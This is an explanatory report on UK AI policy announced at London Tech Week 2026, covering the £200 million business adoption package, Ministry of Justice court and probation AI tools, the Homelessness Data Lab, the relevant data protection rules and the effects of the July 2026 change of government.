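# UK AI measures announced at London Tech Week 2026: business adoption funding, court assistants and homelessness data

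## What was announced, and by whom

Three plans for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in Britain became public during London Tech Week, an annual technology conference that ran from 8 to 10 June in 2026. They were a government package of more than £200 million to help businesses adopt AI, a set of AI tools for the courts and the probation service, and a Homelessness Data Lab, which looks for ways to identify people at risk of losing their homes early enough to help them. Only the justice plan is a government effort to put AI into public services, though news coverage has often presented all three as parts of one. The business package mainly supports private firms and their workers, and a charity launched the Data Lab.

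Ministers announced the package first, on Monday 8 June, at the first AI Adoption Summit, which brought together technology companies, trade unions and industry leaders. The lead department was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), under the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall. The UK government's press release, *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, quoted Kendall and the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, and set out the hope that the UK would become the fastest country in the G7 to adopt AI. On the same day Keir Starmer (2026), then Prime Minister, announced an AI tool for jobseekers in *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026*.

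On Tuesday 9 June, David Lammy, then Deputy Prime Minister, Lord Chancellor and Justice Secretary, announced a plan for the courts. He headed the Ministry of Justice (MoJ), which is responsible for courts, prisons and probation in England and Wales. One of its agencies, HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), runs the courts. Much of the plan concerned the Crown Court, which tries serious criminal cases, usually with a jury, and has a backlog of unfinished cases.

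The ministry's release, the UK government's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, covered four tools at different stages. Every probation officer in England and Wales already had Justice Transcribe, which records and transcribes conversations with offenders. The Immigration and Asylum Tribunals were trying out a similar tool. Judges were "already planning" to use a third to schedule Crown Court cases. The fourth, an AI legal assistant for routine casework, did not yet exist. The release's opening line, that the government "pilots" AI in the Crown Court, was premature, since the ministry promised further down to hold trials in controlled settings before any assistant reached that court.

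Prince William launched the Homelessness Data Lab on Wednesday 10 June, the last day of the conference. It belongs to Homewards, a five-year homelessness programme that the prince began in June 2023 in six UK locations. Homewards is part of the Royal Foundation, the charity of the Prince and Princess of Wales. Homewards' partners in the Lab are LandAid, the property industry's charity, and the American software company Salesforce.

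| Measure | Who announced it | Who pays | Who uses it | Stage on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI adoption package, 8 June | The government, with DSIT in the lead | The government: more than £200 million | Private firms, their workers, some students | Mostly planned; part of the money expands existing schemes |
| Justice AI tools, 9 June | MoJ | The government; no budget in the release | Probation officers, judges, legal professionals and court staff | Justice Transcribe running; tribunal transcription on trial; scheduling tool and legal assistants planned |
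| Homelessness Data Lab, 10 June | The Royal Foundation's Homewards programme | No budget disclosed | Charities, companies and public bodies in the six Homewards locations | Partnership launched; projects still to be developed |

### Two misreadings

The £200 million is mainly for business support and skills, rather than for modernising public services. The largest item, £100 million, expands BridgeAI, a scheme that connects businesses with AI suppliers, expertise and training, and the smaller items go largely to local business support and skills. Public services have a minor part in the announcement. Two AI companies, Synthesia and ElevenLabs, signed memoranda with DSIT that touch on public-sector training or public services, and Great British Railways, the state-owned railway body, was one of 33 organisations that agreed to share information on how they use AI at work. None of this is a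 budget for AI in hospitals, schools or courts. The MoJ's transcription work belongs to the AI Exemplars, a separate government programme for AI in the public sector.

The Royal Foundation, a charity, announced the Data Lab in *Homewards announces the launch of the Homelessness Data Lab* (2026), which quoted no minister. Government is one of three groups taking part, alongside business and the homelessness sector, but the Lab is not a government project. As a result, no minister answers to Parliament for the Lab as a whole, and some of the transparency rules for government departments do not apply to it.

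Press round-ups did much to confuse who had announced what. A typical example is The Next Web's *The UK just committed £1.3 billion to AI hardware, worker training*, published during the conference. The £1.3 billion combines the adoption package with a separate £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan from the same week. It includes no money for the court tools or the Data Lab, but the article covers them under the same headline, and its first sentence credits the UK government with all four. Further down, the article correctly names Homewards as the Lab's founder and notes that the Lab had disclosed no budget, timetable or measures of success.

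The grouping had some basis. London Tech Week (2026) listed the Data Lab and the court tools together in its round-up because Prince William and Lammy had both appeared at the conference. The same list includes a robotaxi service from Uber and Wayve. The Royal Foundation had arranged its launch with the organisers. The MoJ's release mentioned the AI Growth Labs, which are test environments for legal technology firms and were part of the previous day's package. Salesforce, Accenture and NatWest agreed to share workplace data under that package and also joined the Data Lab. The lists are a fair record of the week, but they don't reliably show who owns or funds each measure.

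Secondary accounts also got details wrong. The Next Web said the legal assistants were for judges, but the MoJ had described them as support for legal professionals and staff, with a different tool to help judges schedule cases. The Next Web also reported that Justice Transcribe was already saving probation officers time, when the MoJ had said only that it "could". The conference organisers wrote that probation officers "would gain access" to a tool they already had.

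### The rules on personal data and automated decisions

Britain has no single AI statute covering the three measures, but data protection law applies to all of them. The main laws are the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018, which bind companies, charities and public bodies. The duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use people's data. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) stresses that buying a tool from a supplier does not shift these duties, and that whoever uses an AI output to make a decision about a person answers for that decision. Fines can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Where a use of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, the controller must also carry out a data protection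 impact assessment, a written analysis of those risks. Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* (2026) restates that duty for automated decisions.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the rules on automated decisions, and the new rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is based "solely" on automated processing if no human has any meaningful involvement in taking it, and it is "significant" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. When a decision meets both tests, the controller must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health information, the controller may take it only with the person's explicit consent, or where a contract or the law calls for it and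 there is a substantial public interest.

Most of the tools in the June announcements are supposed to help a person who then decides, so whether the four safeguards apply depends largely on whether that person's involvement is "meaningful". Suppose a council scored households by their risk of homelessness, and an officer offered help only to those at the top of the list. The officer's involvement would be meaningful if they looked into each case and sometimes overruled the score, but probably not if they merely signed off the list. According to Arnold & Porter, the data protection regulator's draft guidance similarly calls for active review before a decision takes effect.

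A parallel set of rules governs law enforcement. Law enforcement includes carrying out criminal sentences, so these rules probably cover much of the probation service's work. Under them, a decision counts as significant only if its effect is adverse. The controller may also withhold the safeguards for reasons such as avoiding prejudice to an investigation or to the carrying out of a sentence. If it does, a person must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

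The regulator's detailed guidance on AI and automated decisions is still unfinished. The regulator, then the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), consulted on a draft from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and Arnold & Porter expected a final version in the summer. On 13 November, the Information Commission's Office's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as "forthcoming". Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 also require the regulator to write a statutory code of practice on the subject. Courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant, but lawyers do not expect it to take effect before 2027. On 30 September, a board-led Information Commission replaced the ICO, with the same role and powers (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026).

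Unlike firms and charities, central government must also publish records of how and why it uses certain algorithmic tools, under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* describes the standard as mandatory for every department and for agencies that serve the public directly, and as recommended for the rest of the public sector, including local councils. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record, from the pilot stage, for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The policy names the MoJ and the prison and probation service among the bodies it covers. It excludes organisations outside the Freedom of Information Act, which rules out charities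 such as the Royal Foundation.

Whether a justice tool needs a record depends on its use. A system that ranks patients for medical appointments needs one, but civil servants can transcribe an internal meeting with an off-the-shelf AI product without one. A tool that proposes court dates for defendants and victims looks closer to the patient-ranking system. Transcription of probation meetings is harder to classify, because the conversations concern offenders and may inform later decisions about them. The legal assistants had not yet been built in June, so they had not reached the stage at which a record is required.

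Since early 2025, the government's controls on digital spending have required departments to comply with the standard, according to PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025). The UK government's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for every relevant tool they had identified as of March that year, though that count excludes agencies. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, put the total at 125 records in April 2026.

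### The change of government

Six weeks after the conference, every minister who had presented these announcements was out of government. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as Prime Minister on Monday 20 July 2026 and named a new cabinet within hours. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists Kendall, Lammy and Reeves among the departures. Alex Norris took over the justice plans as Lord Chancellor and Justice Secretary, and the Privy Council (2026) recorded his oath of office on 21 July. The MoJ kept its structure and one of its ministers of state, Sarah Sackman, while the Data Lab had no minister to replace.

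Burnham has abolished DSIT. Downing Street confirmed on 20 July that the stand-alone science department would go, according to Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026). Two days later, the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* set out where its work was going. The Cabinet Office, under Louise Haigh, received AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models. Science and innovation went to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) under Jonathan Reynolds. The Government Digital Service, which looks after the transparency records, moved to Lisa Nandy's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Kanishka Narayan became Minister for AI, a post in both the Cabinet Office and BIST, and attends cabinet meetings.

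That leaves responsibility for the £200 million unclear. The fact sheet assigns public-sector AI adoption to the Cabinet Office but does not mention adoption by businesses. In late July, the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation* described the exact split of responsibilities between the new ministers as unclear, and warned of confusion and a loss of focus. BIST is the natural department to take over the funding, since it deals with firms and is now responsible for innovation.

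## Where the £200 million for business adoption goes

The £200 million is divided among separate schemes, so firms cannot apply to a single fund, although Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026) described the package as one. The government published the schemes' budgets in several documents on 8 June. The UK government's press release listed BridgeAI, the Tech Towns, the Spärck scholarships and the AI Growth Zones, but left out £20 million for the Early Careers Jobs Alliance, which will look at how young people get their first jobs. That sum was in the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026), a reply to a set of industry reports. Kendall (2026) called it an initial amount in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*.

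| Line | Amount | What it pays for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAI | £100 million | Grants for British AI suppliers and the firms that try out their products | No sign of an open competition |
| New adoption initiatives | £53 million | More Tech Towns; other projects mostly unnamed | No breakdown in the June documents |
| Spärck AI Scholarships | £4 million, apparently inside the £53 million | Up to 50 industry placements for students | Seven more companies had joined by June |
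| AI Growth Zones | £5 million each, so £25 million for five zones | Local firms' use of AI and local skills | Ministers had promised North Wales its share before June |
| Early Careers Jobs Alliance | £20 million | Routes into work for young people | First report due in autumn 2026 |

### Adding it up

The five lines add up to £202 million, which fits "more than £200 million", but that total counts the £4 million for scholarships separately. The press release appears to include it in the £53 million for new initiatives, saying straight after that figure that "this will also include" the scholarship money. If so, the total falls to £198 million.

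The £53 million could also include the Alliance, since it is a new initiative, which would reduce the total to £178 million. If it included the Growth Zone money as well, the total would be £153 million, leaving more than £47 million with no stated purpose. The most likely explanation is careless wording about the scholarships, because the funding adds up to the advertised £200 million only if all five items are counted separately. None of the June documents makes clear which reading is correct.

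The government named one large use for the £53 million, expanding the Tech Town programme, but did not say how many towns this would cover or how much each would receive. It also announced several measures without saying what they would cost, including the AI Economics Institute, a prize for employers, an advisory lab for legal services and a consortium on AI assurance. The money for these may come from the £53 million or from ordinary departmental budgets.

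The scholarship money works out at £80,000 for each of the 50 placements. That is a lot for a placement alone, so it presumably covers other scholarship costs too. Kendall said the scholarship would match master's students with British start-ups, growing firms and large companies. BT, HSBC, National Grid and Universal Music Group are among the new backers.

The package does not include TechFirst, a government programme that teaches technology skills to young people, though their similar budgets could cause confusion. In its interim response, the government put TechFirst's budget at £200 million, while Kendall put it at £187 million on the same day. Adding either figure to BridgeAI's £100 million would far exceed the package's advertised £200 million. TechFirst aims to reach one million young people, 400,000 of them in the most disadvantaged schools.

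On 31 August, ministers announced the *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. It happens to have the same budget as BridgeAI, but it belongs to Sovereign AI, a government unit that invests in British AI start-ups. Through the competition, the state pays for technology to use in public services, whereas BridgeAI helps businesses try the technology.

### How much of the money is new

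In the interim response, the government wrote that it had "ringfenced a new package of support", meaning it had reserved money for a purpose. It is unclear from this wording whether the Treasury gave DSIT extra money or the department set aside part of its existing budget. No one can call the whole £200 million new until the government says which.

Official statements about BridgeAI's funding conflict. The press release referred to expanding the scheme "with £100m", but Kendall told the summit that the government was expanding it "to £100m". Her version makes little sense, because the Hartree Centre's *Innovate UK Launches £100 Million AI Fund for UK Business* (2023) had announced it as a £100 million programme from the start. By the end of 2025, Innovate UK, the national innovation agency, had allocated £74.6 million of that in grants. The interim response describes a £100 million fund to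 which firms "will be able to apply", so the June money is probably a second £100 million.

The Growth Zone money at least partly repeats an earlier promise. AI Growth Zones are areas the government has chosen for data centres and other AI infrastructure, and Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* lists five: Oxfordshire, the North East, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire. Developers there get quicker connections to the electricity grid, easier planning rules and, in some areas, help with power prices. When the UK government announced the North Wales zone, Starmer promised it £5 million for skills and to help local businesses adopt AI. He made that promise well before June, since a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament had already counted all five zones a year after the programme began in January 2025. The June announcement gave every zone £5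 million for the same two purposes.

### What BridgeAI offers a firm

BridgeAI exists because many firms that might benefit from AI don't know what to buy, and many small AI companies have no customers willing to test their products. Innovate UK runs it with four partners: Digital Catapult, a technology innovation centre; the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI; the British Standards Institution; and the Hartree Centre, a public supercomputing centre. Until now it has concentrated on construction, transport and logistics, the creative industries, and agriculture and food processing.

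Much of the help has come as expertise rather than cash. According to Innovate UK's *Bridging the AI divide* (2026), a firm could get a voucher worth up to £15,000 for up to 31 days of work by data scientists at the Hartree Centre. The scientists might review the firm's data, assess whether an idea was feasible or build a first version. Another voucher, worth up to £5,000, gave access to a supercomputer. Small and medium-sized firms could also get up to 16 hours with a scientific adviser from the Turing Institute, and some received three days of free consultancy on standards for managing AI. The scheme also offered training courses.

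Innovate UK usually started with the buyer's problem when awarding the grants. In its *BridgeAI Innovation Exchange*, a competition with up to £200,000 for five-month projects, four organisations each set a challenge. One was United Infrastructure, a construction company that wanted to check automatically whether crews had properly restored the ground after street works. Innovate UK chose 20 AI suppliers to pitch to a panel that included potential customers, and four won £50,000 each to build a prototype. United Infrastructure later reported, without giving figures, that its new app used photographs to find defects before sign-off, which cut repeat visits and fines.

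Eligibility varied between competitions. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public funding body that includes Innovate UK, ran an earlier round called *AI solutions to develop AI competencies in key sectors*. The round offered a share of up to £2 million to projects led by a UK-registered business. Each project had to include at least one micro, small or medium-sized firm, which could be the project leader.

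The new fund follows the same approach, but it targets a different set of sectors and funds tests closer to everyday use. An AI supplier and a business that wants to use its tool will apply together for a grant to test it in the business's live operations. The government wants the money to go to the eight sectors of its Industrial Strategy, which are advanced manufacturing, clean energy, the creative industries, defence, digital and technologies, financial services, life sciences, and professional and business services. Of BridgeAI's original four sectors, only the creative industries are on that list. A builder or a food processor may therefore find it harder to qualify, unless Innovate UK sets aside some money for other sectors.

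The June documents did not give grant sizes, deadlines or the share of costs that firms must pay, and they did not define a "British" AI company. If Innovate UK keeps its earlier test of UK registration, the British subsidiary of a foreign company could qualify, which would weaken the aim of backing domestic suppliers.

### What the earlier scheme achieved

Most of the available evidence on BridgeAI comes from the scheme itself. Digital Catapult, which delivers part of it, wrote the annual report for Innovate UK. No independent evaluation of BridgeAI's effect on firms appears to be public.

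That report says more than 5,000 organisations had received support and more than 1,700 skills courses had been completed by the end of 2025. Its headline figure of more than 820 AI projects funded is doubtful. The grants page lists 417 projects and 824 organisations, so the headline figure may be the number of organisations. The average grant was about £179,000 per project (£74.6 million divided by 417).

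The grants also came early in the scheme. Innovate UK reported that £73.8 million had been allocated by the end of the second year, along with £48.7 million of co-investment. In the third year the total rose by less than £1 million, while the number of organisations supported rose from more than 3,400 to more than 5,000. Most of the increase in organisations must have come from advice, events and training, which reach more firms but usually do less for each one. The new £100 million will fund grants again.

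On results, the report offers these figures:

- Between 60% and 70% of firms with vouchers reported lower costs, higher productivity or better efficiency.
- Of the small and medium-sized firms that had a scientific adviser, 69% reported measurable technical or organisational progress.
- Of the 43 start-ups in the accelerator programmes, 93% were still operating and growing. Their work with 14 larger companies had led to three continuing partnerships.

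These figures don't show what BridgeAI caused. Firms that seek help with AI are probably keener and better prepared than average, and some would have made progress anyway. The report omits the number of firms that answered and the size of any saving, and it has no comparison group. Innovate UK could have created one by following up unsuccessful applicants to the scientific advisers' scheme, which received 483 applications and helped 252 companies.

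The start-up figures also show that tests rarely become lasting commercial relationships, which is the hard part of adoption. The report attributes this to limited access to data, a lack of trust and complicated regulation.

DSIT has commissioned a fuller study of a related scheme from the research company Ipsos. *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (January 2026) examines grants that paid part of the cost of AI training in small professional and business services firms. It covers how the fund ran and where firms stood at the start, so it cannot yet show whether the training worked. BridgeAI's new fund would also need to measure where firms stand before it pays out its first grants.

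### Barnsley, the first Tech Town

The Tech Towns are the part of the package that reaches public services. On 3 February 2026, Kendall named Barnsley, a former coal-mining town in South Yorkshire, as the first. Think Digital Partners' *Barnsley named UK's first government-backed tech town in AI pilot* (2026) reported an 18-month commitment to use AI in education, health, local government and business support, with the results serving as a model for other places. Barnsley Hospital would test tools to speed up check-in, help with triage (deciding which patients to treat first) and improve outpatient care.

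The hospital work has moved more slowly than the announcements suggested. In March, the UK government's *Faster care for patients, less admin for NHS staff* promised the hospital would "begin deploying AI tools", but its plan was for the American technology company Cisco to "scope out" a Healthcare Living Lab from April. There, the hospital, start-ups and academics would try ready-made tools, with priority given to outpatient care and waiting lists. By 3 November, the Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026) still described a pilot that was "testing how AI could improve patient care", and gave no results for waiting times, missed appointments or paperwork.

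The council's use of AI is much further along, but it began two years before the Tech Town. Barnsley Council issued 2,000 licences for Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, around the start of 2024. The Local Government Association's *Pioneering use of Microsoft Copilot* describes staff using Copilot to write up meetings, summarise documents and reduce social care paperwork. People must check everything the tool writes before anyone uses it. Stricter data rules apply in high-risk areas such as children's social care. An ethics board of care workers, housing workers and technical staff considers issues such as consent.

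About 70% of users used Copilot regularly, and staff reported saving time. The 70% figure measures popularity more than benefit, and the council was still working out whether Copilot saved more than it cost. Copilot is also general office software, not a system designed for care. Barnsley Council said in reply to a Freedom of Information request that it had run no specific AI projects in adult social care, and that staff there had the same access to Copilot as everyone else.

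Most of the new activity in Barnsley is training. In August, the Cabinet Office announced the AI Career Launchpad, a scheme worth more than £400,000 that combines six months of training at Barnsley College with paid work placements (*Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work*, 2026). A separate pilot, due to start in September, will teach jobseekers referred by Jobcentres to use AI to find vacancies, improve their CVs and prepare for interviews.

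In November, four projects shared about £800,000 more from the AI Upskilling Challenge Fund. Barnsley College will take mobile training units to hospital and care staff. The training company Atheni will work with 140 people at six manufacturing, engineering and construction firms, and Optimise Cyber Solutions will work with 20 small businesses. A fourth project will help 100 residents, including women returning to work.

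The fund is later and has a smaller reach than ministers suggested in March, when they expected to choose the winners by the summer and hoped to support "hundreds of businesses". The two projects aimed at businesses will train staff at 26 firms, though the other projects may involve more. The money predates the June package, so the awards do not show that the government has begun to spend the £200 million.

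Barnsley's disclosed budgets total just over £1.2 million, excluding the hospital and jobseeker pilots, whose costs are unknown. At that rate, the £53 million could fund dozens of towns. The government has announced nothing on that scale, so it probably intends either to spend much more on each new town or to use most of the money for something else.

### The sector plans

The government published the package alongside a set of AI Adoption Plans, and has said it expects some of the new money to support their best proposals. Eight "AI Champions", mostly senior people from industry, wrote the plans after the government appointed them to work out what was holding back their sectors. In its response, the government called the plans "independent and not formally part of government strategy" and promised only to consider their recommendations. HVM Catapult's *National pilot to scale industrial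 AI adoption and boost manufacturing competitiveness* (2026), from a network of manufacturing research centres, nevertheless presented the manufacturing plan as one the government had unveiled.

The UK government's *AI Champions' Adoption Plans* (2026) summarises six plans published on 8 June. The manufacturing plan proposes "Scan, Pilot, Scale", in which a factory finds a use for AI, tests it in realistic conditions and then extends it across production. The clean energy plan is interim, pending a review of AI in the electricity networks. The recommendations for the creative industries favour tools that help people over tools that replace them. The digital sector's plan led to the Early Careers Jobs Alliance.

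The life sciences proposals include letting approved researchers run AI models on NHS data without the data leaving secure systems, and ensuring that a person always makes the final decision in important processes. The champion for professional and business services found that employees were adopting AI faster than their managers were reorganising work around it.

The financial services plan came later, but before the Starmer government left office. The sector's two champions, Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group, wrote it (Rees and Dhawan, in *AI Adoption Plan*). Defence is the only Industrial Strategy sector without a plan, and techUK, the technology industry's trade association, found no evidence that one was coming (*Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package*, 2026).

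The same obstacles recur across the sectors: a shortage of skills, poor data, uncertainty about rules and trust, and difficulty moving from a pilot to everyday use. These broadly match the government survey findings in DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Research* (2026), where 71% of firms cited a lack of identified uses for AI, the most common barrier, and 60% cited limited skills.

According to the government, the research also found that high cost was a significant barrier for 90% of large organisations and 72% of businesses in the smallest category. If the same firms had answered the same question, cost would have ranked above the lack of uses. The two sets of figures must therefore come from different questions or different groups of firms, and we cannot tell from them whether a grant would help more than advice.

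### How many firms use AI

According to the digital sector's plan, 25% of British firms use at least one AI technology, rising to 39% in the digital sector. The creative industries' plan gives a figure of 51% for creative firms. The two plans probably relied on different surveys, since it would be surprising if creative firms were so far ahead of technology firms.

Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on what counts as use and which firms are surveyed. A firm may count as a user because one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or because AI runs its production line. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) survey that the government used to compare sectors leaves out finance companies, which are probably heavy users, and its industry categories are broader than the Industrial Strategy's. A survey of larger companies worldwide, cited by Innovate UK, found that 88% used AI in at least one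 part of the business in 2025, but only 7% of those surveyed described their use as "fully scaled". The 88% figure is compatible with 25% of all British firms using AI, because most British firms are very small.

The share of UK businesses using AI grew from 15% in September 2024 to just over 20% in June 2025, according to ONS data reported by Innovate UK. If the 25% figure comes from the same series, the share has since risen by about another five percentage points. In 2024 the share was 28% in Denmark and 25% in Sweden, though the European survey uses a different method.

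The government considers Britain comparable with Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium. In the June documents, it did not specify which survey it would use to judge its G7 goal, or whether "fastest" refers to the growth in adoption or its level. The distinction matters because a country with few users can increase adoption quickly and still be behind. Nor would a higher adoption rate prove that firms were benefiting, as the government itself argues that the real gains come from redesigning how a business works.

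### Criticism, and progress since June

techUK welcomed the package, including its focus on particular sectors and on learning from other firms, but called delivery "the real test". It wants to see how the government designs, funds and carries out each scheme, and has formed a coalition of trade associations to hold ministers to their promises. techUK is hardly a detached judge, as it is a partner in the Alliance and in the assurance consortium. But its members would be among the main beneficiaries, and if even they are reserving judgement, the announcement alone should not count for much.

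Others doubt that adoption is the right target. In November, the British Chambers of Commerce (2026) published a collection of essays that included "Britain's AI problem is not adoption. It is capability" by Nisreen Ameen, a professor at the University of Reading. Jason Mashinchi, who runs Cambridge Kinetics, calls adoption "an operations problem, not a technology problem" in the title of another. Both objections matter here because the package's largest item pays firms to test AI products, and a grant does little for a company whose managers cannot reorganise the work.

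The government argues that most of the benefits of past technologies went to the countries and firms that used them well, rather than to the inventors. It also accepts part of the criticism. In its interim response, it cited evidence that the best-managed firms are around ten times as likely to adopt AI, and named skills as a main barrier. BridgeAI's promised help with skills partly addresses this, but the government did not say in the June documents how much of the £100 million will fund it.

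The abolition of DSIT then put delivery in doubt. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that peers used an urgent question in July to press the new government on its funding and strategy for AI and science. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) found experts divided over the reorganisation. On 11 September, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that ministers had admitted that parts of the old department still had not been assigned elsewhere.

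The Tech Town programme, at least, has continued after the change. The Cabinet Office announced Barnsley's August schemes with the Department for Work and Pensions, and the November awards with BIST, the new business and science department. This suggests that the departments share responsibility and the Cabinet Office leads.

BridgeAI is the scheme with the most money, but Innovate UK does not appear to have opened a competition for its new £100 million by early December, six months after the announcement. There is also no sign that any firm has received a grant from it.

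## Tracking AI's effect on jobs and training workers

The June package also included measures to study AI's effect on jobs and prepare workers for it. The most ambitious is the AI Economics Institute, a research body inside government that HM Treasury and DSIT set up jointly. Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund.

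### The AI Economics Institute

Most estimates of AI's effect on work measure exposure, meaning how many of a job's tasks AI might be able to do. An accounts clerk may score highly even if their employer has never bought an AI tool. According to *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), the UK government's prospectus for the Institute, a fuller picture needs evidence of how far firms actually use AI and how deeply they have built it into their operations. The Institute plans to draw on surveys, administrative records and companies' own data, and link them where it can. It will then build dashboards for government departments that break down adoption and its effects by region, sector and demographic group.

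The Institute will also build economic models. Forecasts of AI's impact depend heavily on assumptions, such as how readily firms will replace workers with software and how quickly people who lose their jobs will find others. The Institute is supposed to test these assumptions and work out how different paths for AI would affect jobs, prices and the public finances.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes the Institute as "not a policy-setting body", so ministers could do nothing even if it found that AI was destroying junior jobs. The Institute has promised to publish only "selected analysis", which would allow the government to withhold awkward findings.

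Ministers made Johnson an AI Ambassador in November 2025, before he became chair of the Institute. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *AI to power national renewal* (2025) gives his focus as "accelerating adoption while ensuring the benefits are broadly shared". That brief gives him some reason to hope for good news, so it matters more that the Institute publishes its data and methods.

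The abolition of DSIT in July removed one of the Institute's two parent bodies. The UK government's fact sheet on the reorganisation did not mention the Institute. The Cabinet Office and BIST are plausible replacements for DSIT. In early August, a Commons committee wrote to three secretaries of state to ask where DSIT's teams would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026).

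### What companies have agreed to share

Some of the Institute's data will come from the AI Adoption Insights Agreement, under which employers voluntarily report on their use of AI. The UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026) lists 37 signatories, including Amazon Web Services, Cisco, National Grid and Xero, which were not among the 33 in the press release.

The signatories commit to sharing aggregated data with the Institute. This may include examples of how they use AI, support staff and redesign their processes. Each firm decides what to provide, and the government does not expect sensitive or proprietary information. The agreement has no common set of questions and no penalty for a firm that sends nothing. techUK, itself a signatory, wants continued clarity on what firms share and on the standards for holding and linking the data.

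Signatories also promised to meet after six months to review progress and plan the next phase. The six months end on 8 December 2026, and no report of a review appears to have been published by early December.

The data could still help the Institute decide what to measure properly, because large employers can describe which uses of AI continued past the pilot stage, what training staff needed and which jobs changed first. If the same firms answered the same questions every six months, the Institute could also track changes within each firm.

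The data cannot show how common AI is in British business, because the firms chose to take part. Most are large, and many sell AI or help others use it, including Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce and Accenture. A company that had used AI to cut hundreds of jobs would have little reason to join, and if it did, it could leave the cuts out.

Aggregate figures can also hide job losses among junior staff. Suppose a firm with 1,000 staff cut its junior posts from 200 to 100 and hired 100 experienced people. Its total headcount would not change, though half of its junior jobs had gone. Even detailed figures would not by themselves show whether AI was the cause. To find out, the Institute would need to compare the firm with similar ones that had not adopted AI.

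The government has a better source for the share of firms using AI, its *AI Adoption Research*. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025, and the researchers weighted the answers to represent firms of different sizes and sectors. The *AI Adoption Research Report* found that one in six businesses used AI and that most had no active plans to start. This survey may also miss some AI use, because interviewers asked for the person in charge of technology, who may not know which colleagues use a chatbot without permission. The ONS describes the measurement of AI use as still evolving.

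Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI separately promised "close collaboration" in a joint statement with the government and agreed to share insights about how people in the UK use AI. The companies can see details that surveys miss, such as which tasks people give to a chatbot and how those tasks change from month to month. But each company sees only its own users, and its records don't show whether an employer later hired fewer people. All four also have a commercial interest in what the research finds.

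The joint statement does not name any datasets or set a date for sharing them. Its only deadline was for the government to set up a working group with the companies by the end of June 2026, and it is unclear whether that happened. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported on an earlier voluntary deal, DSIT's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. More than seven months after signing it, DSIT had run no trials under it, which the government admitted only in reply to a Freedom of Information request.

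### Entry-level jobs

The Early Careers Jobs Alliance is looking at what happens to first jobs when AI can do the routine work that new starters used to learn on. According to the UK government's *Entry-level jobs support, AI bootcamps and tech training*, the Alliance will map how entry-level work is changing and help businesses redesign junior roles while keeping the route into a career open. It will start with digital and technology firms and later cover all eight Industrial Strategy sectors. Its co-chairs are Mike Clancy, general secretary of the trade union Prospect, and Katie Gallagher, who runs the industry body Manchester Digital and wrote the digital sector's adoption plan.

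The Alliance will look at jobs themselves and at how employers divide work between junior staff, senior staff and software. As techUK points out, most earlier government work on AI and employment concentrated instead on training people for jobs.

Nobody has yet established how much AI has contributed to the shortage of entry-level jobs. In June, techUK concluded from newly published data that there was no causal evidence so far that AI was affecting entry-level hiring at scale. But in a survey reported in Lancaster University's *Employers call youth worklessness a national crisis*, 36% of employers said they had cut entry-level jobs for people aged 16 to 24 in the previous 12 months. Medium-sized and large employers were about twice as likely as small ones to have done so.

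In the same survey, 43% of employers said they had invested in AI or automation that had reduced the number of entry-level roles. That is more than the share that had cut such jobs in the past year, so some may have been counting earlier cuts or posts they would otherwise have created. "Automation" also covers technology much older than chatbots. However, in *AI and Early Careers* (2026), a joint study by Prospects and the Institute of Student Employers, most employers expected entry-level hiring to remain stable over the next three years. Surveys like these cannot separate the effect of AI from that of a weak economy.

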